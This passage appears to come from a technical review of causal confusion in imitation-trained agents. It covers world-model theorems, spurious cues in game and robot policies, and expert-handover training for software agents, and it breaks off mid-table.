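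| 1,000 sub-goals | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

An agent that can pursue long goals must have an accurate model even if it is unreliable. If δ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at 100 sub-goals, the error bound for a transition with 50% probability only widens from 7.5 to 10 percentage points. But the agent may know very little about rare events. At this length, the error bound for a 1% event is larger than 1 percentage point, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

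In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its actions show which one it pursues. Suppose a robot can press a switch that works with unknown probability. It can aim for the switch to work at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent robot picks the more likely goal, so if its choice changes at k = 70, the switch works about 70% of the time. Longer goals give better estimates because the share of presses that succeed varies less by chance when there are more presses.

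Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not contain such a model. It can choose the action most likely to succeed without estimating its probability of success.

The result has limited bearing on distribution shift. It concerns the probabilities of one unchanging environment, so an agent could satisfy it with a sufficiently accurate record of how a shop's software behaves today and still fail after the software is updated. The 2024 theorem and its extension cover changes to the environment, but they require much more of the agent.

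### What a test of robustness can and cannot show

Success on a few shifts does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Suppose a tester asks the pump agent only about pumps that someone has certainly overheated or certainly cooled. An agent that orders whenever it reads the word "overheated" makes no errors. But it would order wrongly if told that a pump had a 55% chance of overheating and would otherwise keep working, because the chance of failure would be only 44%. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still reveal some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not establish how much.

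Some tasks also allow complete robustness without a causal model. The refund agent that always reads the customer's message and refunds damaged items will be right however the staff assign priority tags, and it doesn't need to know why they assign them. The assumption that the best policy must depend on the environment excludes this task. If the message didn't mention the damage, the agent would have to rely on the tag and know how a new tagging policy changes what the tag means.

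The theorem also does not establish how the agent stores its knowledge. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that either can be computed from the other. An enormous table listing the right decision for every possible shift would qualify, though few people would say it understands pumps. A language model cannot store such a table, so it has to generalise, but the theorem does not show that it does so by reasoning about causes.

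Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. They point out that this makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs under this assumption is also needed when it has to detect the shift itself. In practice, though, no agent can have low regret if a shop changes its return period and gives no sign of it.

Even after seeing the new statistics, an agent may not be able to identify the shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both interventions produce the same frequencies. In the paper, the agent assigns a probability to each possible shift and updates it after every observation. Ceriscioli and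 Mohan prove that a standard class of planning methods still works with these probabilities, provided the agent starts with the right causal model.

Failure under a shift is also weak evidence that the agent lacks a causal model. The agent may have an accurate causal model of the pump but miss the shift or make a mistake in a long calculation. It may also choose the right action but format the command incorrectly, for example when a tool's input field has a new name. Even with a causal model, the agent still has to work out a good policy. A tester can help separate these explanations by asking the agent to predict the effect of an intervention before asking it to act. If the agent predicts correctly but then acts badly, this suggests that the problem is something other than a missing causal model.

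### Whether static data leave large models confused

Richens and Everitt conclude that if a training method produces low regret under all local shifts, its data must contain enough information to identify the causal model. Records of two correlated variables generally don't show which one affects the other, so no method can guarantee robustness from such records alone.

An argument from 2022 draws a broader conclusion about language models, that they will remain causally confused however large they and their datasets become. It has four premises:

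1. Fixed training data contain correlations that depend on causes the data leave out.
2. A model trained to minimise its average error will learn to use these correlations.
3. In use, the model will meet situations in which they no longer hold, partly through its own actions.
4. Fine-tuning will not fully correct the result.

In the standard illustration, 90% of people wearing shorts buy ice cream on sunny days, and 25% do on other days. The model's data include what people wear and buy, but not the weather. In a town where 80% of the people in shorts are out on sunny days, the right prediction for someone in shorts is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. In a cloudier town where only 40% are, the right prediction is 51%. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns predicts 64%, which is wrong for each. Adding data from the town where the model will be used doesn't solve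 the problem unless the records are labeled by town.

Acting on the correlation between shorts and ice cream sales is worse than predicting from it. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, that people wear shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of others, and that wearing shorts has no effect on appetite. Suppose also that 83.5% of people in shorts buy ice cream, compared with 31.5% of everyone else. A model that hands out shorts to sell more ice cream might predict a gain of 52 percentage points, but sales would not change.

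One objection to the premise about missing causes is that text describes causes. People write that hot weather sells ice cream and that the moon causes tides, and a model has to learn such facts to predict the next word. They also write about experiments and about the difference between correlation and causation. Most people also learn most of their science by reading. In the refund example, nobody can tell from the shop's records whether tags break vases, but any large language model has been trained on enough text to learn that they don't. Defenders of the argument doubt that models learn these ideas robustly enough to use them outside familiar problems. This doubt is somewhat justified for a fine-tuned agent, which may be able to explain why a tag is irrelevant and still base refunds on it.

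A second reply is that a network can infer factors missing from the data. The forum comment *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* argues that a network could discover a hidden factor behind shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, much as Mendel discovered factors of inheritance he could not see. Defenders answer that a model trained on static data can never confirm which hidden factors are real, and that Mendel had to do experiments.

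A network may not need confirmation of the weather to predict well. Suppose 95% of people in shorts buy sunscreen when it is sunny and 5% when it isn't. Without sunscreen in the data, the right predictions for the two towns differ by 26 percentage points. With it, they differ by about 4 points for people who bought sunscreen and 9 for those who didn't. Leaving the weather out of the data therefore matters much less for prediction, but only if the data contain good evidence of it. To decide whether to hand out shorts, a model that has inferred the weather must also encode the fact that shorts do not affect appetite.

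One objection to the premise that training will favour spurious correlations is that causal structure compresses the data better. A true causal structure explains many correlations, while shortcuts need a separate rule for each. As a model with limited capacity has to fit more data, it should therefore come to favour the true structure. This would fit the evidence that larger imitators become more causal in experiments with planted cues. The model might also learn both the true structure and the shortcuts, and remain uncertain about which correlations will last.

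The compression argument applies better to pretraining than to fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model trains on enormous amounts of varied text, so a bad shortcut leads to many wrong predictions. The refund agent is fine-tuned on a narrow set of cases, and too few of them contradict the tag for training to penalize the shortcut much.

Agents seem likely to meet unfamiliar situations, although critics suggest that sufficiently broad data might leave nothing unfamiliar. An agent's own mistakes create histories that no expert would have produced. The critics' suggestion is even less plausible for tasks that nobody has yet done.

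Proponents of the argument are least sure of its premise that fine-tuning will not fix the problem. A confused model could fail at first, then lose its confusion by learning from its failures. Proponents reply that if developers continue the same kind of training on newer data, the model may replace old spurious correlations with new ones. They grant that it would be better for the model to learn from its own actions where it is deployed, though a sudden shift could do harm before any update. Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the model this kind of experience. A model that handed out shorts in a simulated town would quickly learn that this does not increase ice cream sales. But such training corrects only for what the simulator varies. If every simulated customer with a tag also has a damaged item, reinforcement will reward the tag rule as well.

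The theorem supports the argument's claim that certain causal facts cannot be learned from certain kinds of data. But the argument does not show that a model trained on other text that describes those facts will fail to use them, so its conclusion is too strong. For fine-tuned agents, the serious question is whether training on a narrow set of cases makes the model use a shortcut instead of knowledge it already has.

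### Learning to experiment without experimenting

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked how much agents can learn about causes through passive learning, which means learning from recorded data without acting. They trained agents purely by imitation, but the expert in the recordings intervened on its environment, and the agents could also intervene after training.

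In one environment, five variables affect one another through a causal graph that changes in every episode. The agent can first intervene on each variable and see what happens, and is then told to make one of them as large as possible. The researchers kept certain causal links out of the training data. In the test, the agents discovered these links by experiment and used them to reach the goal.

The agents could do this because the same strategy works for every graph. They try each variable, see which one moves the target most, and then use that one. An imitator can learn this strategy without having seen the link it will later find. The recordings also avoid the false inferences that Ortega and colleagues describe. Because the expert tests every variable whatever the graph, its choices reveal no private knowledge, and an imitator has no reason to treat its own choices as evidence about the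 graph.

Lampinen and colleagues then used a more complex environment in which the agent had to work out which feature of the objects mattered. In one version, the features were perfectly confounded in training, so the agent could not tell from the expert's actions alone which one the expert was using. Agents that also learned to predict written explanations of the right answer generalised according to the feature in the explanation. Language models could also generalise a strategy of experimenting from a few examples in the prompt, with the help of explanations and reasoning.

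These results weaken the claim that training on static data must leave a model confused, since the data can contain experiments and explanations. They do not show that a model could learn the same thing from a log of refunds that contains neither. The agents in these tests could also experiment safely before pursuing their goal. An agent in a live shop has fewer chances to find out what a tag means by approving refunds at random.

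The confounded version is the most useful result for fine-tuning. It suggests that when two features are perfectly correlated, developers can choose which one an agent learns to use by adding a sentence of explanation to each example. They have to know which feature is right, but they don't have to find cases where the two point to different answers.

### Looking for the mechanism inside the network

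Researchers cannot test behaviour under every possible shift, so they have also tried to predict failures from a model's internal computation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether this computation on an unfamiliar input predicts if the model's answer will be correct.

In one of their five tasks, models must decide whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. The correct procedure checks whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the two results. The shifted tests changed details irrelevant to the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or, in a task about identifying people in a sentence, changing the language of the names. These changes lowered the models' accuracy, although the correct procedure had stayed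 the same.

The researchers first locate the procedure's intermediate results inside the network. They run the model on two ordinary inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as it should under the procedure. If replacing the activity that seems to represent "above the lower amount" reliably changes the answer in this way, that activity plays the corresponding causal role.

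Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, then tests a new input in three steps:

1. Run the model on the new input and record its answer and the activity at the location found earlier.
2. Insert that activity into runs on several familiar inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how strongly these runs now favour the answer the model gave to the new input.

If they favour it strongly, the answer probably came from the usual procedure and is likely to be correct. Otherwise, something else about the input probably produced it. A simpler method, value probing, measures how clearly the internal activity falls on one side of the boundary between two values, such as "above" and "below".

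Huang and colleagues compared these methods with earlier ones that use the model's own confidence or classifiers trained on internal activity chosen without regard to its causal role. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the new methods roughly matched or slightly outperformed the model's confidence. On shifted inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

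The study supports the idea that features with a causal role in a model's computation remain informative when other features no longer are. But "causal" here refers to causes inside the network. A refund agent's reading of the priority tag could be an internal cause of its decisions even though the tag is a spurious cue in the shop.

To apply the method to this agent, researchers would have to specify the right procedure themselves and search for an internal variable that represents damage. The tag and the damage agree in 98% of ordinary cases, so activity that represents the tag would pass almost every check on those cases and could be mistaken for that variable. Like someone testing the agent's behaviour, the researchers would need cases in which the two disagree. The search would also be much larger than in the study, because an agent's decision may depend on dozens of earlier commands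 and replies, while the study's tasks have short prompts and procedures that were at least partly known in advance.

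## Experiments with a known misleading cue

The most direct way to test whether an imitator relies on a spurious cue is to add one deliberately, so that researchers know it doesn't determine which action is right. They can then train one policy with the cue and one without it, or break the link between the cue and the right action at test time, and attribute the difference in behaviour to the cue. The first such experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used networks far smaller than any current language model. Later ones used game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and robot policies that start from a model pretrained on images and text.

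### The previous action as an extra input

In the driving example of de Haan and colleagues, the dashboard light reveals the driver's previous action. The researchers recreated this situation in five standard control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to what the imitator could see. Two were simulated physics problems: MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and Hopper, which features a one-legged robot. The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the researchers printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. Experts in these tasks often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well without being a reason for it.

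Each policy trained with the cue had a control with the same architecture and demonstrations but no cue. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted them better than its control but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, policies with the cue either needed many more demonstrations than their controls to reach the same reward or never reached it. The cue took no information away from the imitator, so the worse performance came entirely from how the imitator learned to use it.

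A standard statistical method fails to identify the true causes of the expert's actions from the MountainCar demonstrations. The method checks whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add nothing new. The two true causes scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the planted cue scored 0.027.

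The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find the causes by trial:

1. Train a single network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of its inputs each time, and tell the network which inputs it can see.
2. Pick a subset, let the network attempt the task with only those inputs, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate from all the attempts so far how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and favour the helpful inputs in the next pick.
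4. After enough attempts, keep the most promising subset.

MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight subsets. The researchers described a Pong screen with 30 numbers, which gives about a billion subsets, so step 3 rates the inputs one at a time instead of trying every subset.

The method identified exactly the true causes after a few dozen attempts at MountainCar or Hopper. It also worked well in Pong and UpNDown, where another network first compressed each screen into numbers meant to describe separate things, such as the ball and the paddles. The results got worse when the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs so that each one combined information from all of them. A variant that used an expert's answers about disputed states instead of rewards did not help in the Atari games.

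The method needs separate inputs, which seriously limits its use with language-model agents, because their state is a long text with no short list of variables to switch off. It also uses rewards from the environment, so the information that shows the cue is misleading comes from experience rather than the demonstrations.

### Policies that repeat their last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argued that causal confusion often takes the form of a "copycat problem", in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. For example, suppose a 100-frame recording shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets 99 frames right, but it never drives off when it controls the car. They expect this problem when an expert's consecutive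 actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its history. Nobody has to plant the cue, because two successive camera frames may be enough to reveal what the driver was doing.

Researchers trained imitators on six simulated robots, giving each imitator joint positions from the last two time steps but no speeds. To measure how much the imitators copied their own past actions, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The network's error was roughly 3 to 40 times lower on the imitators' actions than on the experts', so the imitators were much more repetitive than the experts they had learned from. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some imitators of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

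The table gives the average reward per attempt for four of the six robots.

| Robot | One time step | Two time steps | Two time steps, with training against copying | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second time step made copying possible, but it raised the reward for five of the six robots because it also shows how fast the joints are moving. The cue planted in 2019, by contrast, contained no information the imitator needed. Deleting the history would remove the joint speeds along with the cue.

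Wen and colleagues therefore try to remove only the information that is useful solely for copying the previous action. They train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its history, and they train the policy to make this network fail while still predicting the expert's next action. The second network also receives the next action, so the policy gains nothing by discarding information that the previous and next actions share. On Hopper, a version of this method had about ten times the plain imitator's error on held-out expert actions but more than twice its reward (683 against 293), so a developer choosing between the two by held-out error would have picked the policy with the lower reward.

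The remedy had limits even on these small problems. DAgger outperformed it on all six robots when given enough expert queries (1,000 for most robots and 500,000 for Humanoid), and the remedy's gains were not yet significant when the policies took images as input.

How much the copycat problem affects language-model agents depends on how often their experts take the same action twice in a row. If a driver changes pedals once every two seconds, copying the previous action is right in 39 of 40 frames at 20 frames a second, but in only one of two at one frame a second. Successful ALFWorld trajectories rarely contain the same command twice in a row, so a model that copied its last command would have a very high training loss. The copycat problem therefore probably doesn't explain why language-model agents repeat failed commands.

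### Larger models and more hours of play

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, asked whether imitators come to rely less on such cues as the models and datasets grow. They began with a toy version of the brake light. The policy sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. The right rule is to brake for obstacles. But obstacles stay for several frames, so the brake light is usually on when the car should brake. To measure which signal a trained network follows, they set the two against each other:

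c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A network that follows the obstacle has a large positive c, and one that follows the light has a negative c. Networks with more layers reached a high c sooner. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, although it can represent the correct rule. If training used the standard log-probability loss, this network must have been learning too slowly to show progress, because its loss has no suboptimal local minima where it could get stuck.

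The toy data also include frames from which the network can learn to follow the obstacle instead of the light. Whenever an obstacle appears or disappears, the light is briefly wrong, and the expert acts on the obstacle. If obstacles last ten frames with ten clear frames between them, the light and the obstacle disagree in 2 of every 20 frames. Extra layers helped the networks learn from those frames, but would not have helped if the two signals had always agreed.

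For the main experiment, experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of play in over 40 video games, including DOOM, Need for Speed and Minecraft. The researchers trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch to predict the players' keyboard and mouse actions from recent frames and actions. Including the recent actions made the models play more like humans but also encouraged them to copy those actions, especially when there was little training data.

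Nobody can list the right causes of every key press in a commercial game, so Yue and colleagues measured something narrower. They replaced some frames in a recording with frames from a different scene of the same game, left the action history alone, and calculated how much the model's predictions changed:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) ).

Here f is the model's probability distribution over the next action, o is the original frames, õ is the altered frames, and a is the action history. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The sum runs over many points in many recordings. A model that only copied its past actions would score zero.

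The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except in the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million of the 500 million frames in this comparison. This is good evidence that larger imitators with more data depend less exclusively on their own past actions, but weaker evidence that they have found the right causes, because a policy that braked whenever it saw the dashboard light would also score well.

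The score also rises with a model's confidence. A model whose probability of braking falls from 90% to 10% when the frames change scores about 22 times as high as one whose probability falls from 60% to 40%, although both have switched from braking to not braking. Training tends to make models more confident, which may partly explain why the score kept rising after models had begun to overfit and their predictions on held-out data were getting worse.

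The evidence about depth comes almost entirely from the toy problem. The four large models, from smallest to largest, had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers, so the model with 600 million parameters was shallower than both smaller models.

Play improved less regularly than the score. In a simple shooting game the researchers built for testing, the largest model achieved a net 37 hits and the others between 21 and 28. On a race track, the largest model took 37 seconds per lap, the same as the 300-million-parameter model. These are averages of only three runs. The researchers also pretrained a model on roughly ten times as much video, using another network's predictions of the players' actions. This model had a much lower held-out loss than the same model without the pretraining, but human judges did not significantly prefer its play.

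### A small imitator that gained nothing from more data

Results were less encouraging in a robot version of Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a small network to imitate an expert policy, using datasets of 80,000 to 5 million steps. With 60 times more data, the network explained 67% of the variation in the expert's held-out actions instead of 44%. But at every dataset size, it did about 0.015 goals per episode worse than the expert in simulated games.

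The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because prediction improved with more data in both. Yue and colleagues compared how well models of different sizes played, all trained on the full dataset. They did not report how well models trained on less data played, so more data might not have improved play in their study either.

Size is the most obvious difference. The Klask imitator has two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 parameters, while the smallest game-playing model has 150 million. The Klask network may be too small to represent the expert's policy, but Sohm and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with other architectures.

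The data also differ. All the extra Klask data came from one policy playing against itself, so it mostly added more of the same situations. The video-game data came from many players, and less than 1% of it showed a person taking over after a model had got stuck. Sohm and colleagues attribute their flat curve to covariate shift and expect methods like DAgger to help. When they trained the imitator on human play, a collision could push its peg to a part of the board the demonstrations did not cover, and the peg then drifted to the wall.

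The expert's actions may also have had a cause that was hidden from the imitator. In the human recordings, the velocity inputs nearly reveal the action, so the researchers blanked them out in their imitation experiments. If they did the same with the expert policy's data, the imitator could not see how fast the ball was moving, although the expert could.

The gap was small to begin with, at about one goal in 67 episodes of at most five seconds each, and the expert itself won only 10% of its games against a recreational player. The study is therefore a weak test of whether scale helps against misleading cues, and it included no planted cue. It does show that better prediction of an expert need not lead to better play, as already seen in Pong and Hopper.

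### Robot policies that follow the camera instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models are the robot policies most similar to language-model agents. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in the fine-tuning data of π0, a model of this kind already trained on large robot datasets. They filmed all the demonstrations of one instruction from one camera position and all those of another from a second. They then tested each instruction with the camera in the other position. The robot often ignored the instruction and did the task that had gone with that camera position in training. Human judges rated this tendency on a scale starting at 0 (never).

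| Fine-tuning data | Reliance on the camera position | Success on the new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own camera position | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus artificial images from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

Given the result for the third object, developers may be able to weaken a misleading cue without collecting every missing combination of task and camera position. The added demonstrations never showed either of the original tasks from the other position. They only showed that the camera could move while the task stayed the same.

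Xing and colleagues explain the role of diversity with a formula. Suppose a dataset has two equally large parts that share no tasks and no camera positions, and that the two vary independently within each part. The normalised mutual information between task and camera position, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is

I = 4 / (C + 4).

Here C is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of the tasks and of the camera positions in each of the two parts. Entropy measures variety, so it is 0 for a single option and 2 for four equally common ones. With one task and one position per part, C is 0 and I is 1, which means the camera position fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and positions per part, C is 8 and I is one third, but the camera position still identifies the part a demonstration belongs to, which rules out half of the tasks. Variety within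 the parts makes the cue less informative about the exact task, while overlap between the parts can remove the cue.

Adding variety can make a model generalize worse if each variation appears with only one task. In a simulated experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. A smaller model's success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero.

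Ordinary robot data have some of the same structure. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, combines datasets that different laboratories made in their own rooms with their own tasks. When Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears in only one of the datasets.

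### Changed layouts and meaningless instructions

Researchers can also test whether a finished model relies on a suspected cue by changing that cue, even if they did not plant it. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, tests models on the tasks they trained on, with changes to the objects' starting positions that are too small for a person to see. Leading models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moves the objects further, alters their appearance, rewords the instructions, changes the background or sets a slightly different task.

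Success rates fell to nearly zero when researchers moved the objects or changed the task. On one group of tasks with moved objects, the models OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time. The robot arm typically reached for where the object had been in training. The models also failed to combine skills they had. For example, one could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but could not do both when given a single instruction.

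Stable results were not always a good sign, because a model that ignores its instructions will appear robust to any rewording of them. One model controlling a robot arm had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movements. It also grasped at the empty spot when they removed the bottle, and picked up a tin of soup when they put one there instead.

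The tests with meaningless instructions are weaker evidence than those with moved objects. A meaningless instruction has no right response, so doing the usual task for that scene may be a reasonable guess. When an object was moved, the instruction remained valid and the camera showed where the object was. But if a bottle was always in the same place during training, nothing required the policy to learn to locate it. Zhou and colleagues call this memorisation, and it is also expected when location and object are equally good predictors in the training data.

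Other researchers have reported the same insensitivity to language. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, tests on LIBERO-Plus, a second extension of the benchmark, showed it in vision-language-action models generally, and CofactVLA attributes it to the volume of visual input, which overrides a short instruction. Models trained by imitation can learn to use instructions, however. In a maze in the game Quake, the model of Yue and colleagues pressed all three buttons needed to open a door in about 20% of trials without an instruction and in about 80% when instructed to press the red buttons.

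An extra input can still make a modern system perform worse. In a simulated test from the residual-imitation study, π0.5 had to place a soft pad on a target. It succeeded in 57.5% of attempts alone and in 95.0% with corrections from the small network trained on an operator's interventions. When the network also received the movement that π0.5 had proposed, success fell to 40.0%, lower than without corrections. However, the pads covered more of the target area on average than when π0.5 worked alone.

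The same study suggests that recent general-purpose models perform better under some of these changes. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a LIBERO-Plus task, putting a mug in a microwave, with varied camera positions and robot starting positions. They had chosen the task because π0.5 performed especially poorly on it. Without fine-tuning for the task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8% of attempts, and in 99.6% after the researchers added descriptions of an operator's corrections to its prompt. These results come from only one task, and on another, attaching a camera to a tripod, the same model never succeeded before it received corrections.

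### From planted cues to ordinary agent data

Researchers control the cue in experiments like the one with two camera positions, so these experiments establish that the cue causes a failure and that changing the data fixes it. The π0 result also shows that extensive pretraining alone does not prevent a model from learning a shortcut when it is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset.

These experiments cannot show how often ordinary fine-tuning produces the same failure. The camera position matched the task in every demonstration, while the tag in the refund example was wrong in 2% of cases. Most cues in real logs are probably even weaker, and the logs may contain hundreds of partial cues at once. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify which shortcuts policies learn from large mixed datasets or which matter most.

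The meaning of a cue may also matter. To a small network, the number in the corner of a Pong screen is only a pattern of pixels. A language model has learned about priority tags and refunds from its training text, and this knowledge might make it less likely to rely on the tag, or more likely if the tag sounds like a good reason for a refund. Experiments on robots and games cannot settle this, but tests with text agents come closer, such as those that rename the available actions without changing the task.

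Researchers can also plant only the cues they think of. Yue and colleagues found that their models did well on recorded games but poorly in live play, partly because the software processed the images differently in the two settings. Only the training frames had gone through video compression, and the training and playing programs used different functions to shrink each frame, though the results looked identical to a person. The researchers measured the effect of compression by giving a model the same scenes in compressed and uncompressed form and comparing its predictions. This kind of check can reveal that a model depends on the format of its training data even when nobody knows which detail it has learned.

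## Training software agents on the states they reach themselves

An agent can take 80 turns to fix a bug in a large code base, so an agent trained to imitate an expert has many chances to reach states the expert never reached. Two research groups have adapted DAgger to this problem. They let the student model act for part of a task and have a stronger model supply the right actions from there. Both groups tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. The benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another, but researchers can still use it to compare ways of training smaller ones.

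### How far a student drifts from its expert

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, began by measuring the drift. Their expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The students were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already been trained on the expert's trajectories. They generated 50 attempts with each model on ten randomly chosen bug-fixing tasks.

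At every turn, an embedding model converted the whole history into a list of 4,096 numbers, such that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to the lists from ten attempts at a time. They then computed the Fréchet distance d between the student's distribution and the expert's:

d² = |μ_S − μ_E|² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^{1/2}).

Here μ is the average list, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the lists spread around that average, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the student's histories have the same average and covariance as the expert's.

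The gap between the students' states and the expert's dipped slightly over the first ten turns, climbed steeply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Different samples of the expert's attempts stayed close to one another throughout, so small samples alone don't explain the gap. Imitation training had not kept the students in the states the expert reached.

The distance is harder to interpret as a measure of harm. Later turns add to the history without removing anything, so a difference at turn 5 is still there at turn 40. A student that reads the same files in a different order also drifts from the expert, perhaps without performing any worse. If the expert finishes most tasks early, its late turns come only from its longest attempts, which may be unusual.

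### Handing over to the expert partway

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the student start a task and the expert finish it:

1. Draw a random turn between 0 and 30 for the handover.
2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's own format for prompts and tool calls, and let the expert continue. Nothing tells it that another model took the earlier turns.
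4. Run the project's tests on the final patch and discard the trajectory if any test fails.
5. Train the student on the expert's turns. The student's own turns remain in the history as context, but the researchers mask them, which means that they leave them out of the loss.

In one example, the student had to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. When given a list of files to skip, yamllint checked them anyway. The student spent 29 turns, mostly rereading the same three files in 50-line pieces. The expert then took over, viewed two more pieces, and noticed that the code accepted a single string but not a list. It wrote a script to reproduce the error, fixed the code and ran the tests. Trajectories the expert produced alone would not show how to recover from those 29 turns.

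In DAgger, by contrast, the expert suggests one action in each state and the learner stays in control. Lauffer and colleagues chose longer expert turns because they could test a completed attempt but not a single suggested command. However, their method loses DAgger's guarantee because many of the states in its data are still ones the expert reached.

The 32-billion-parameter student had first trained on 2,000 expert trajectories. The table gives its success rate on SWE-bench Verified after various kinds of further training.

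| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 more expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 handover trajectories and 961 expert ones | 39.0% |
| 961 handover trajectories and 2,000 expert ones | 40.0% |
| Handover data without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Handover data without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the models that scored 36.0% and 40.0%, because they trained on almost the same number of trajectories. The difference is 20 tasks out of 500. In a smaller training set of 2,000 expert trajectories, replacing about half with handover trajectories led to 23 more solved tasks.

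Without masking, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The student then trained on its own detours as well as on the expert's repairs, since both were part of attempts that passed the tests once the expert fixed the bug. At this size, training on attempts that the student had completed alone did even more damage, although the researchers kept only those that passed the tests. Masking made no difference in the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 17% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset, with or without it, up from 13.3% before the training.

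The repetition filter removes any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or with at least 20 consecutive file views. It removed under 4% of the data for the larger model, but leaving those trajectories in cost 3.6 percentage points. This is odd at first sight, because masking already excludes the student's repetitive turns from the loss. A likely explanation is that the expert sometimes continued the student's pattern after taking over. In the yamllint example, its first two actions were more file views. (That example has more than 20 views in a row, so the filter as described would have removed it.)

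If the method works by covering states far from the expert's path, later handovers should help more. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with equal amounts of data and found success rates of 31% for handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% at turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% at turns 16 to 30. Success rose with later handovers, as expected, but the highest and lowest rates differ by only eight tasks.

The pattern of failures gives less support. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the failed attempts. Among those that ended without a patch, it classified the agent as stuck in a loop in 53.7% for the best mixture and 50.0% for training on expert trajectories alone. Training on examples like the yamllint one would seem to help agents escape loops, yet loops made up at least as large a share of these failures as they did with expert trajectories alone.

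### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger by choosing at random, before each turn, whether the teacher or the student would act. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family.

The researchers also tried a variant in which the student acts alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher takes over, much as in the handover method. The table compares both with three other training methods on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one of these, on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own actions.

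| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
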